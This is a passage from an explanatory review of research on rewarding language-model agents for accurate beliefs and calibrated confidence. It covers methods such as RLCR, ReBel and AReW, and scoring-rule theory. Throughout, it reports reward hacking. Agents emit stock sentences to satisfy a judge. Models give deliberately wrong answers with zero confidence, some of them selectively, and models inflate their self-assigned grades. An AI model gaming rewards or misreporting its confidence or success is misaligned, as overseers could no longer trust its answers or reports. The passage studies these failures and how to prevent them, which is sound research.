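| Before training | 0.21 |
| Actions only | 0.28 |
| Current state | 0.56 |
| Any reasoning it liked | 0.67 |
| Predicted next state | 0.68 |
| Current and next states | 0.76 |
| Current and next states, with belief reward and improved credit assignment | 0.82 |

Only the last row includes a reward for correct descriptions. The model had already reached 0.76 by writing down both states when it was rewarded only for completing the task and using the required format. Writing out a belief can evidently improve an agent's actions even if nobody checks the belief.

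The rise from 0.76 to 0.82 has two possible causes, because Wang and colleagues also changed how training assigned credit. Their new method estimates how much better or worse each turn went than expected, then spreads that estimate over the words the agent wrote in that turn. The picture task used only the credit method, since it has no changing state to describe. When the researchers tested each change separately, the belief reward consistently improved training, while the credit method gave significant but inconsistent gains. Most of the combined improvement came from Sokoban, where success rose from 0.61 to 0.79. With InternVL3-2B, a model from another family, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.39.

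### Stock sentences and a stricter judge

Some agents learned to satisfy the judge without describing the state in front of them. The clearest examples come from FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid to reach a gift while avoiding holes. Late in training, the agent often predicted, "The player will be at the position of the gift." This was true in one published example, but in another the gift was still above and to the right of the player. The judge had instructions to accept any prediction once the player had reached the goal, so the sentence was certain to earn a reward on at least some turns.

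Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking. They found it especially in agents trained with the improved credit assignment, which made the agents better at maximizing whatever the judge rewarded. Stock phrases alone are weaker evidence of hacking, because the agents' language also became more uniform without a belief reward.

In response, the researchers had a language model turn each description into a list of facts, which an ordinary program then compared with the true list. The program calculated an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's stated facts that are true and the share of the true facts that it stated. If the agent states two of four true facts and nothing false, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the F1 score is 0.67. The researchers also tracked the agent's most frequent sentences. In Sokoban, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if a description was one of these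 sentences and had an F1 score below 0.7, so the agent could repeat an accurate sentence without penalty.

This scoring is harder to satisfy with vague statements, but it still doesn't reward honesty about uncertainty. Suppose two facts describe the state and the agent is sure of only one. Stating only that fact gives an F1 score of 0.67. Adding a guess about the other gives 1 if the guess is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises the average score whenever the guess has more than a one in three chance of being right, so the agent can gain by asserting something it considers probably false.

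In *What You Think Is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) make a different objection, that an agent can learn to describe a dead end perfectly without realizing it should have gone another way. They therefore added a reward for surprise, which grows with the difference between what the agent predicted and what it sees. In their tests, adding this to VAGEN's rewards raised the average score from 0.81 to 0.86. On its own, such a reward could also encourage bad predictions, because the same network chooses the actions and writes the predictions. The full version kept the reward for accurate descriptions, which works against this.

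### Rewarding a separate belief writer

In VAGEN, one network describes the state and acts. Agent-BRACE, the system whose labelled claims appeared earlier, trains separate networks for the two jobs. The acting network sees the goal, the latest observation and the written claims, but not the full history, so it depends on the claims for anything it needs to remember. Singh and colleagues reward the belief writer with

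format × ¼ × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success).

The format term is zero if the output lacks the required structure, and this cancels the whole reward. The tracking term measures whether the new claims follow logically from the old ones and the latest observation. The correctness term measures how well the claims and their certainty labels match the true state. A language model judges both tracking and correctness. The success term rewards the belief writer if the agent completes the task.

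The diversity term is the entropy of the labels, so it is highest when the belief writer uses all seven labels equally often. Singh and colleagues included it to stop the writer from giving every claim the same label. Like a reward for certainty, it depends only on the report, but it has the opposite effect. Late in a game, an agent may have good reason to be sure of nearly everything, and it would then lose some of this reward by labelling its claims honestly. Even so, the writer became more certain as games went on, with the share of claims it labelled "confirmed" rising from 21% to 52%.

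The training method divides the belief writer's rewards by their standard deviation within a group. Bereket and Leskovec found that this step can push reports towards certainty even under a proper scoring rule. The diversity term may partly offset that effect, but two opposing distortions do not necessarily produce good calibration.

Averaged over three kinds of text game, Agent-BRACE succeeded more often than an agent that Singh and colleagues trained only on outcomes, by 72.8% to 58.3% with one language model and 79.3% to 74.0% with another. With the second model, however, Agent-BRACE did worse in cooking games, which neither agent had trained on, succeeding 69.0% of the time against 75.5%. These comparisons also include the effect of replacing the history with written claims. In the test described earlier, removing only the extra belief rewards had a large effect with one model and a small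 effect with the other.

### Using later observations instead of the true state

When a designer cannot look up the true state, the agent's later observations can provide a partial check. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, give the example of an agent that believes a key is in a box, opens the box and finds it empty. Their method, ReBel, has the agent mark each item on a fixed list of statements as true or false before it acts. The belief reward is

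number of statements the next observation supports ÷ number it can check.

If the next observation settles three statements and supports two of them, the reward is 0.67. If it settles none, there is no belief reward for that turn. The program stores statements that the agent marked as true but that can't be checked yet. When a later observation settles one of them, the program assigns the reward to the turn on which the agent made the statement.

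This method doesn't require a record of the true state, but it tests only beliefs about what the agent happens to see. An agent that never opens the box is never penalized for being wrong about its contents. The statements are also either true or false, so the agent cannot express a probability.

ReBel also uses beliefs to choose which actions to compare. Many training methods judge an action by comparing it with others taken in the same situation. Exact matches are rare when part of the world is hidden, so ReBel compares actions from turns on which the agent held the same beliefs. On simulated household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 93.2% of the time with ReBel and 72.8% with ordinary outcome training. On a simulated shopping site, the rates were 75.1% and 56.8%.

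The belief reward accounts for only part of this improvement. The project's web page, *ReBel*, describes a test on the household tasks that added the method's parts one at a time. Success rose from 60.9% to 78.1% when the agent wrote down its beliefs, to 93.0% when training also compared actions taken under the same beliefs, and to 96.9% with the belief reward. The reward raised success the least, by 3.9 points, but it was added last, when there was little room for improvement. It cut the failure rate by more than half, from 7.0% to 3.1%.

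*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that depends less directly on the true state. After each turn, the agent scores how well each possible action would explain the change between its own descriptions of the states before and after its action. The reward is higher if the action it took scores well above the best alternative. This checks whether the agent's account is coherent, but a false account can be coherent too. For example, if the agent tries to push a box through a wall and wrongly writes that the box moved, the push still explains the change it described. The full version therefore also uses a judge that compares the descriptions with the true state, as in VAGEN.

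### What agents learn without belief rewards

Rewarding only the outcome can improve an agent's results without teaching it to gather or use evidence. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, using tasks where an agent has to ask questions. In one task, the agent questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. In another, it works out a user's preferences by asking them to compare items. During training, the agents' rewards rose, but their questions became no more informative and their belief updates improved only slightly.

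Zou and colleagues call this pattern information self-locking. An agent that makes poor use of answers gains little from a good question, so training does little to reinforce good questions. If the agent asks poor questions, it gets few useful answers from which to learn better belief updates. To test the first half of this explanation, the researchers kept the questions and answers the same but replaced the agent's belief updates with those of a fixed rule or a stronger language model. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward.

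They also tested how much the medical agent relied on the patient, by replacing every answer with "Unknown".

| | Normal answers | Every answer "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

Training raised accuracy by 19.75 points with normal answers from the patient and by 25 points without them. The agent had become better at answering from the initial description of the case, but the patient's answers added only half as much accuracy as before. A measure of how consistently the agent kept to its first judgement also rose, from 78.7 to 92.8. Together, these changes suggest that the agent was learning to ignore the patient. The rise in consistency alone would not be a fault, since an agent with better first judgements has less reason to change them.

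Zou and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument. Let I measure how much an ideal Bayesian observer would learn from the agent's questions, and let C measure how much the agent's own belief in the truth rises. Under their assumptions, when both are small, one training step of size η can improve them by at most about

ηαC for I, and η(β₁I + β₂C) for C,

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If I and C are both near zero, so are both limits. The result shows that escape is slow, not that it is impossible. The definition of C also counts only rises in belief, so an agent whose belief swings up and down would appear better at tracking the truth than one whose belief rises once.

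### Correcting the direction of each step

Zou and colleagues propose AReW, a remedy that uses only the direction of a change in belief. Each question gets a mark of +1 if it draws out useful evidence and −1 if it doesn't. Each belief update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the true answer rises and −1 if it falls. Training normally adjusts a step according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse it was than expected. AReW adds λ/P to the advantage of each positive step and subtracts λ/N from that of each negative step, where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative steps in the episode and λ sets the strength of the correction. AReW makes no correction if either number is zero.

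These corrections always add up to zero within an episode, so AReW avoids the problem that clipping creates. If a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.85, back to 0.5 and up to 0.85 again, the two rises get λ/2 each and the fall gets −λ, and the swings earn nothing extra. But because the size of a change doesn't matter, a jump from 0.5 to 0.99 gets the same mark as a move to 0.85. AReW therefore teaches the agent to move its belief in the right direction, but not how far.

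The table shows test results for one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four of the seven main tasks. The last two involve diagnosing technical problems.

| Task | Outcome reward only | With marks for questions | With marks for questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preferences, three features per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Medical questions | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
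| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

Across seven tasks and two language models, rewarding an agent for its beliefs as well as its questions gave better results than rewarding questions alone in 11 of 14 cases. This is fairly direct evidence that belief feedback helps, because nothing else differed between the two setups.

Zou and colleagues also tested how accurate the marks had to be by reversing some of them at random. Their theory requires only that the marks be right more often than wrong, after weighting each by its effect on training. In the preference task, reversing 10% of the marks lowered the score from 80.3 to 40.0, but reversing 20% lowered it only to 65.0. With half reversed, the marks contain no information, yet the score was still 30.3, compared with 18.3 for outcome reward alone. Something other than the accuracy of the marks, perhaps ordinary variation between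 training runs, can apparently change these scores by more than ten points. That could explain some of the smaller gains in the table, but not the 62-point gain in the preference task.

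## Scoring confidence in answers the agent chooses itself

In the two-door example, the designer decides which event the agent assigns a probability to. An agent that answers open questions chooses the event itself, because it first picks an answer and then reports its confidence, which is the probability that the answer is right. It can therefore improve its calibration by picking answers whose correctness is easy to predict, and the easiest are answers that are certainly wrong.

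### Why rewarding correctness encourages guessing

If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". The reward also doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so training doesn't reward the model for stating it accurately.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Beyond Binary Rewards* using HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question. A third of the questions came with both needed paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so a well-calibrated model should be sure of some answers and unsure of others. Training Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers then asked the model how confident it was, its calibration error and average Brier loss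 were both 0.37. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would score the same on both, because 37% of the answers were wrong.

### Adding a Brier score

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) as a remedy. It subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence c from the reward for correctness, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². At a confidence of 0.8, these rewards are 0.96 and −0.64.

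If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting an honest confidence (c = p). That expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results in one theorem. In the two-door example, after one sound from the left, answering "left" with confidence 0.85 has an expected reward of 0.72, compared with 0.02 for answering "right" with confidence 0.15.

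During training, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and its confidence in that answer. The table compares this model with the original model, a model trained on correctness alone, and the correctness-trained model paired with a second network trained only to estimate whether that model's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

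| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates how much the model learned about its individual answers. A model that always reported a confidence of 0.62 would have almost no calibration error and a Brier loss of about 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR did teach the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% after training on correctness alone.

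Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the correctness-only model was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis. Training on mathematics gave similar results, with calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changing, from 72.9% to 72.7%. However, the separate confidence network matched RLCR's calibration on mathematics and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

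An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The RLCR model's confidences on such questions were also inconsistent. They often added up to more than 1 across several sampled answers to the same question, even though at most one of those answers could be right.

RLCR has reduced accuracy more when tested by other researchers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared it with correctness-only training on mathematics problems. Accuracy was lower by 0.6 points with Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points with a Llama model. They were testing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune RLCR carefully. But some loss is plausible, because RLCR gives a model comparatively little reward for its first progress on hard questions. An honest report earns p² on average, where p is the chance of success. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore increases the expected reward by only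 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. When the reward is for correctness alone, either improvement adds 0.10.

Lee and Lee's method has the agent also report its confidence in the reasoning behind its answer. It penalizes a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With the Llama model, the method lost 2.8 points of accuracy instead of 7.4, and its calibration error on unfamiliar questions was 0.19, compared with RLCR's 0.28. However, the extra penalties make the scoring rule improper. If both have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 0.4 in the answer. Lowering reported confidence may help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would make a calibrated model underconfident.

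### Answering wrongly on purpose

The reward for correctness in RLCR also keeps the agent from gaining by giving answers it knows are wrong. If the Brier score were the only reward, an honest agent's expected score would be −p(1 − p), which is below zero whenever the agent is unsure. An agent that gives an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would always score 0, the highest score possible. In the two-door example, it could answer that the object is on the roof and report that this is certainly false. Tan and colleagues call this strategy confidence reward hacking.

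Adding a reward for correctness prevents the hack only if that reward is large enough. Suppose the Brier score has a weight of k. An honest report then has an expected reward of

p − kp(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 1 − k + 2kp, which is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. The expected reward therefore rises with p everywhere only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe weight. With k = 2, an honest agent with a 40% chance of being right expects a reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence earns 0.

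For any k above 1, the deliberate error is better whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is one half when k = 2. The slope at k = 2 is negative only when p is below 0.25, so an agent with a 40% chance of being right would lose by giving an answer slightly less likely to be right, but gain by giving one that is certainly wrong. An agent can always make its answers worse by answering seriously some of the time and writing gibberish the rest of the time.

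With a log score of weight k, a right answer earns 1 + k ln c and a wrong one earns k ln(1 − c). An honest report has an expected reward of

p + k(p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)),

and the slope is 1 + k ln(p/(1 − p)). As p approaches 0, the logarithm falls without limit, so the slope is negative for small enough p however small k is. The expected reward starts at 0, which is what a deliberate error earns, and then dips below it. With k = 1, erring on purpose is better whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Reducing k shrinks this region but never removes it.

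### A test for safe rewards

Tan and colleagues generalize these results to any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They call a reward non-hackable if honest confidence is always best and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward of an honest report. In the weaker form of their theorem, this holds if and only if

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0),

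where f(0) and g(0) are the values that the rewards approach as confidence falls to 0. The first condition makes the rule proper. If the ratio is always strictly below zero, honest confidence is the only best report, and improving the answer always raises the expected reward. A reward for correctness alone passes only the weaker test, because its ratio is zero and every stated confidence earns the same.

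The second condition compares right and wrong answers only at the lowest confidence, 0. This is enough because G, the expected score of an honest report, is convex. The slope of G at c is f(c) − g(c), which is how much more a right answer scores than a wrong one at that confidence. A convex curve's slope is smallest at its left end, so if G doesn't slope downwards at 0, it never does. A non-hackable rule therefore needs a convex G that never falls.

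The expected Brier score, −p(1 − p), falls as p rises from 0 to one half. A reward of 1 for a correct answer adds 1 to the slope everywhere, which is just enough to keep the total from falling. The slope of the expected log score goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward is enough. Damani and colleagues therefore extend their theorem only to bounded scoring rules, with a sufficiently large reward for correctness.

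A designer can still use the log score by forbidding very low confidences. Tan and colleagues had their models state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to probabilities between 1/202 and 201/202. They chose k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. At the lowest confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 1 + k ln(1/202) = 0 and a wrong one gets slightly less than 0, so the agent never gains by answering wrong on purpose.

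### The link to abstaining

Rewards can discourage guessing in the same way as exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. In a version that Tan and colleagues take from Adam Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold set by the designer. An agent that maximizes its expected reward should answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer earns −3. An agent with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 from answering and should answer, while one with a 60% chance expects −0.6 and should abstain.

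This rule reveals only whether the agent's confidence is above or below t. To obtain a full probability, a designer can ask the agent for its confidence c and let a program sit the exam on its behalf at every threshold. The program answers when t is at most c and abstains otherwise. If the designer gives threshold t a weight of w(t), the total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

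Reporting an honest confidence is best for the agent because the program then answers exactly when the agent would want it to. An agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 in effect abstains from every exam and earns 0. An honest agent expects to earn at least 0, because its program answers only when the agent expects to gain or break even.

Choosing w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a weighted exam of this kind, plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong ones, where the constant for right answers is at least as large.

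Sometimes a designer wants the agent to give up on questions it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting from f and g their values at a chosen confidence t, so that the expected reward of an honest report decreases with p below t and increases with p above t. Applied to RLCR, this gives an honest agent an expected reward of (p − t)². But a deliberate error earns t², which is more than (p − t)² for every p between 0 and 2t. With t = 0.25, the agent would gain by giving up on any question where its chance of being right was below one half, which is twice the threshold the designer intended.

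### Deliberate errors in practice

To test whether training leads models to use this hack, Tan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct with each kind of reward. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can itself distort confidence. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA, grouped by how many of the two needed sources were present, and on medium-difficulty problems from DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics questions.

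| Reward | Both sources | One source | Neither source | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |

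The models trained on the Brier score alone learned to get nearly every question wrong. When the Brier score had double weight, the models hacked the reward selectively. Compared with correctness-only training, their accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth when both sources were present and by more than half when neither was. By the end of training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Selective hacking is harder for a developer to notice, because overall accuracy can still rise during training if the model improves on the questions it continues to answer.

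The theory does not predict exactly where the hack appears. On the easiest third of the DeepMath problems, the correctness-only model was right 53% of the time, so on many of these problems an honest answer should have earned more than a deliberate error under the double-weighted Brier score. Yet training with that score reduced accuracy there to zero. The model may have stopped trying to answer correctly early in training, when it was less likely to succeed, and then had no way to discover that its chances had improved. On the hardest third of another mathematics set, BigMath, correctness-only training reached only 32% accuracy, but the double-weighted Brier score lowered this by less than half a percentage point. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds the hack.

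### Leaning towards caution or boldness

Non-hackable rewards differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, reporting 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with reporting 0.7. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Under the hybrid, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130 and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.047, so an agent that is unsure of its chance of being right does better to report a confidence that is too low than one that is too high.

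These differences come from how sharply G curves at each confidence. As in Schervish's theorem, the curvature at a given confidence is the weight the rule gives to decisions with that threshold. RLCR has the same curvature everywhere. The hybrid's curvature is 1/(1 − c), which grows as c approaches 1, so overstating confidence moves the report to where errors are penalized more heavily. Tan and colleagues built a family of rules whose curvature is proportional to 1/(c + 1/k), which is largest at low confidences. With k = 4, reporting 0.9 in the same example lowers the expected reward by 0.018, and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.024.

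After training on BigMath, the correctness-only model was the most overconfident, and a model trained with an extreme member of that family (k = 1,000) was slightly less so. The models trained with RLCR and the hybrid were well calibrated. The other models and question sets mostly followed the same order, the one exception being Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

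A non-hackable reward can still harm accuracy. On the DeepMath problems of medium difficulty, training with the hybrid reward gave 22.6% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for RLCR and 39.4% for rewarding correctness alone. This is a clear exception to what Tan and colleagues describe as largely similar accuracies among the non-hackable rewards. The hybrid may do worse because it rewards early progress even less than RLCR does. Under the hybrid, raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.016 to the expected reward, about half of what it adds under RLCR. The theorem guarantees that improvement never lowers the expected reward, but the gain may be too small to learn from.

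### Several answers at once

A single answer and confidence say little about the alternatives. A doctor who is 40% sure of tuberculosis also needs to know whether the next most likely disease is pneumonia or cancer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to models that list several different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences:

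Σᵢ zᵢ − (1/K) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²,

where K is the number of answers and zᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's squared error has a weight of 1/K, well within the limit of 1, so no answer on the list earns more by being deliberately wrong. When only one answer can be right, a separate formatting reward keeps the confidences from adding up to more than 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time. They compared it with a single-answer RLCR model that they sampled three times. Its responses often repeated one another, even when the answer was uncertain. Coverage in the table is the paper's score for how many right answers a set contains. The first-answer figures for the single-answer model refer to one of its responses. In the medical task a patient can have several acceptable diagnoses, and in the programming task different programs can solve the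 same problem.

| Task | Coverage, single-answer model | Coverage, three-answer model | First answer right, single-answer model | First answer right, three-answer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% |
| HotpotQA with missing sources | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% |

Listing several answers improved coverage on all three tasks, but in diagnosis the model's first choice became less reliable. The single-answer model would therefore be better for someone who must act on one diagnosis, though the list might be preferable for deciding which tests to order. The lists also took less computation, averaging 510 tokens (words or parts of words) in diagnosis, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses. Puri and colleagues report that the confidences were better calibrated for the sets as a whole.

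### Forecasting agents

When a question lists the possible outcomes and the agent must divide its probability among all of them, the agent cannot deliberately choose a wrong answer. A proper scoring rule then needs no added reward for correctness. Questions about future events often have this form, and their outcomes eventually become known.

*AlphaBet* describes a language-model agent trained in this way on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent searched a news archive, read articles, ran calculations and reported a probability for each outcome. It forecast most events on several dates, each time with access only to articles published by then. Its reward was the Brier score of each forecast, with penalties for invalid formats. All the events took place after the release of the underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, so the model couldn't have memorized the outcomes.

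On 230 later events, training lowered the average Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. A forecaster with no information, who gave every outcome the same probability, would have scored a loss of 0.771, so the untrained agent was only slightly better than that. On a second set of questions, FutureX, the loss fell from 0.612 to 0.528. The trained agent still did worse than the crowd of human forecasters on the first set. Its average log score was about 0.40 below the crowd's, compared with 0.73 below before training.

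The agent could have improved by finding better evidence or by turning the same evidence into better probabilities. To separate the two, the researchers saved the news articles that the agent found before and after training and gave them to several models that could not search. Every model had a lower Brier loss with the trained agent's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both agents had the same articles, the trained agent's loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained agent's, and with no articles it was 0.035 lower. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from assigning better probabilities, and a good part of that did not depend on reading the news.

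Training on several dates per event also helped. An agent trained on only one date per event had a loss of 0.668, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. Letting the agent carry notes from one date to the next did not help further (the loss was 0.630). Each forecast was rewarded separately, so training gave no credit for notes that improved later forecasts.

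*AlphaBet* also extends Bereket and Leskovec's analysis of GRPO to questions with more than two outcomes. When GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, training pushes the reported probability of outcome i towards a value proportional to qᵢ/σᵢ, where qᵢ is the ideal probability given the evidence and σᵢ measures how much the scores of the sampled reports vary when outcome i occurs. If two outcomes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the scores vary twice as much for the second, the target for the first becomes 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15) ≈ 0.82. With more outcomes, the division can make forecasts too confident, make them too cautious or move probability from one outcome to another. In the experiments, it made them too confident. Brier and log scores steadily worsened during training, while the top choice was correct about as often as before.

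## Reports that also affect the agent's other rewards

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice only if the agent's other rewards don't depend on the report, but they often do. Suppose a coding agent reports the probability that its program will pass a hidden test, and a reviewer who has not seen the test result decides whether to accept the program. Each additional 0.1 of stated confidence raises the chance of acceptance by 0.02, and acceptance gives the agent a reward of 1. The agent then gains an expected 0.2 per unit of stated confidence, on top of its score for accuracy.

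### How far a stake moves the report

Let p be the agent's belief and r its report. Suppose the agent earns λ times the Brier score plus k for each unit of stated confidence. Its expected reward is

−λ(r − p)² − λp(1 − p) + kr.

The slope with respect to r is k − 2λ(r − p), which is zero at

r = p + k/(2λ).

With λ = 1 and k = 0.2, the agent overstates its belief by 0.1. If its belief is 0.7, it reports 0.8, which lowers its expected Brier score by 0.01 and earns it an extra 0.02 from the reviewer. If its belief is 0.9 or higher, it reports 1.

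For small errors, the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain grows in proportion to it. Overstating by 0.01 loses 0.0001 and gains 0.002, which is twenty times as much. Even a tiny stake therefore distorts the report a little. The same is true of any strictly proper rule with a smooth G, because the line for an honest report is tangent to the curve and a small misreport loses almost nothing.

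The table shows how the distortion depends on λ when k is 0.2 and the belief is 0.7.

| Weight λ | Best report | Brier score lost | Net gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.0400 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Doubling λ halves the distortion but never removes it. To keep the overstatement below 0.01, the designer needs a λ of at least 10, at which point the belief score starts to outweigh the task reward. An honest agent with a belief of 0.7 would get −0.9 if the event happened and −4.9 if it didn't. That difference of 4 depends only on luck, while acceptance of the program is worth 1. If the agent also chooses the answer it is scored on, a weight above 1 can reward deliberate errors, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments. With people, raising the payments from a proper scoring rule can itself bias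 the reports of those who dislike risk, as Armantier and Treich (2013) showed through theory and experiment in *Eliciting beliefs*.

Changing the scoring rule can help more than raising λ. Under the log score, the best report satisfies r = p + kr(1 − r)/λ. With λ = 1 and k = 0.2, an agent that believes 0.7 reports about 0.74, compared with 0.80 under the Brier score. An agent that believes 0.95 reports 0.958, but would report 1 under the Brier score.

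If the designer knows k, they can also correct each report by subtracting k/(2λ). This fails only for reports of 1, which could come from any belief of 0.9 or more.

### Cancelling the stake

A designer who knows the agent's stake in a decision can instead subtract it from the reward. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty the forecaster's best choice exactly when it equals a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the mayor's decision. The mayor can promise to deduct whatever benefit her decision gives the forecaster, without announcing her threshold in advance.

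Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecaster reports a probability of 0.4 or more, and the rental benefits the forecaster by 0.05 on the scale of the Brier score. Without a deduction, a forecaster who believes 0.3 will report 0.4, losing 0.01 in expected score to gain 0.05. Forecasters with any belief between about 0.18 and 0.4 will do the same. Deducting 0.05 whenever she rents the hall removes the incentive to misreport. If she underestimates the benefit and deducts only 0.04, forecasters with beliefs between 0.3 and 0.4 will still misreport. This deduction cancels four fifths of the benefit but shrinks the range of misreported beliefs by only a little over half, because forecasters will misreport by up to the square root of the remaining benefit.

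Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and notes that the temptation to misreport is greatest near the threshold, where the two places are almost equally good for the mayor and a wrong choice does her little harm. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the incentive but doesn't eliminate it.

The result assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision. People can see whether it rains wherever the ceremony is held, and the designer can run a hidden test on a program even if the reviewer rejected it. But if a reviewer rejects a plan because the agent sounded unsure, nobody finds out whether the plan would have worked.

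### Agents that grade their own work

The distortion is most severe when the report alone determines the reward. In the formula, λ is then 0, and the agent earns the most reward by reporting the highest value allowed. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested this on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles. In two of the three conditions, they also graded their own answers from 0 to 1. The grade was the reward in one of these conditions, while in the other the reward depended only on the true quality of the answer.

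For summaries, the average grade exceeded the average true score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model that never graded itself. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade was not the reward, the models did not inflate their grades on film reviews or arithmetic. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so an agent can learn to do a task and to exaggerate its success at the same time.

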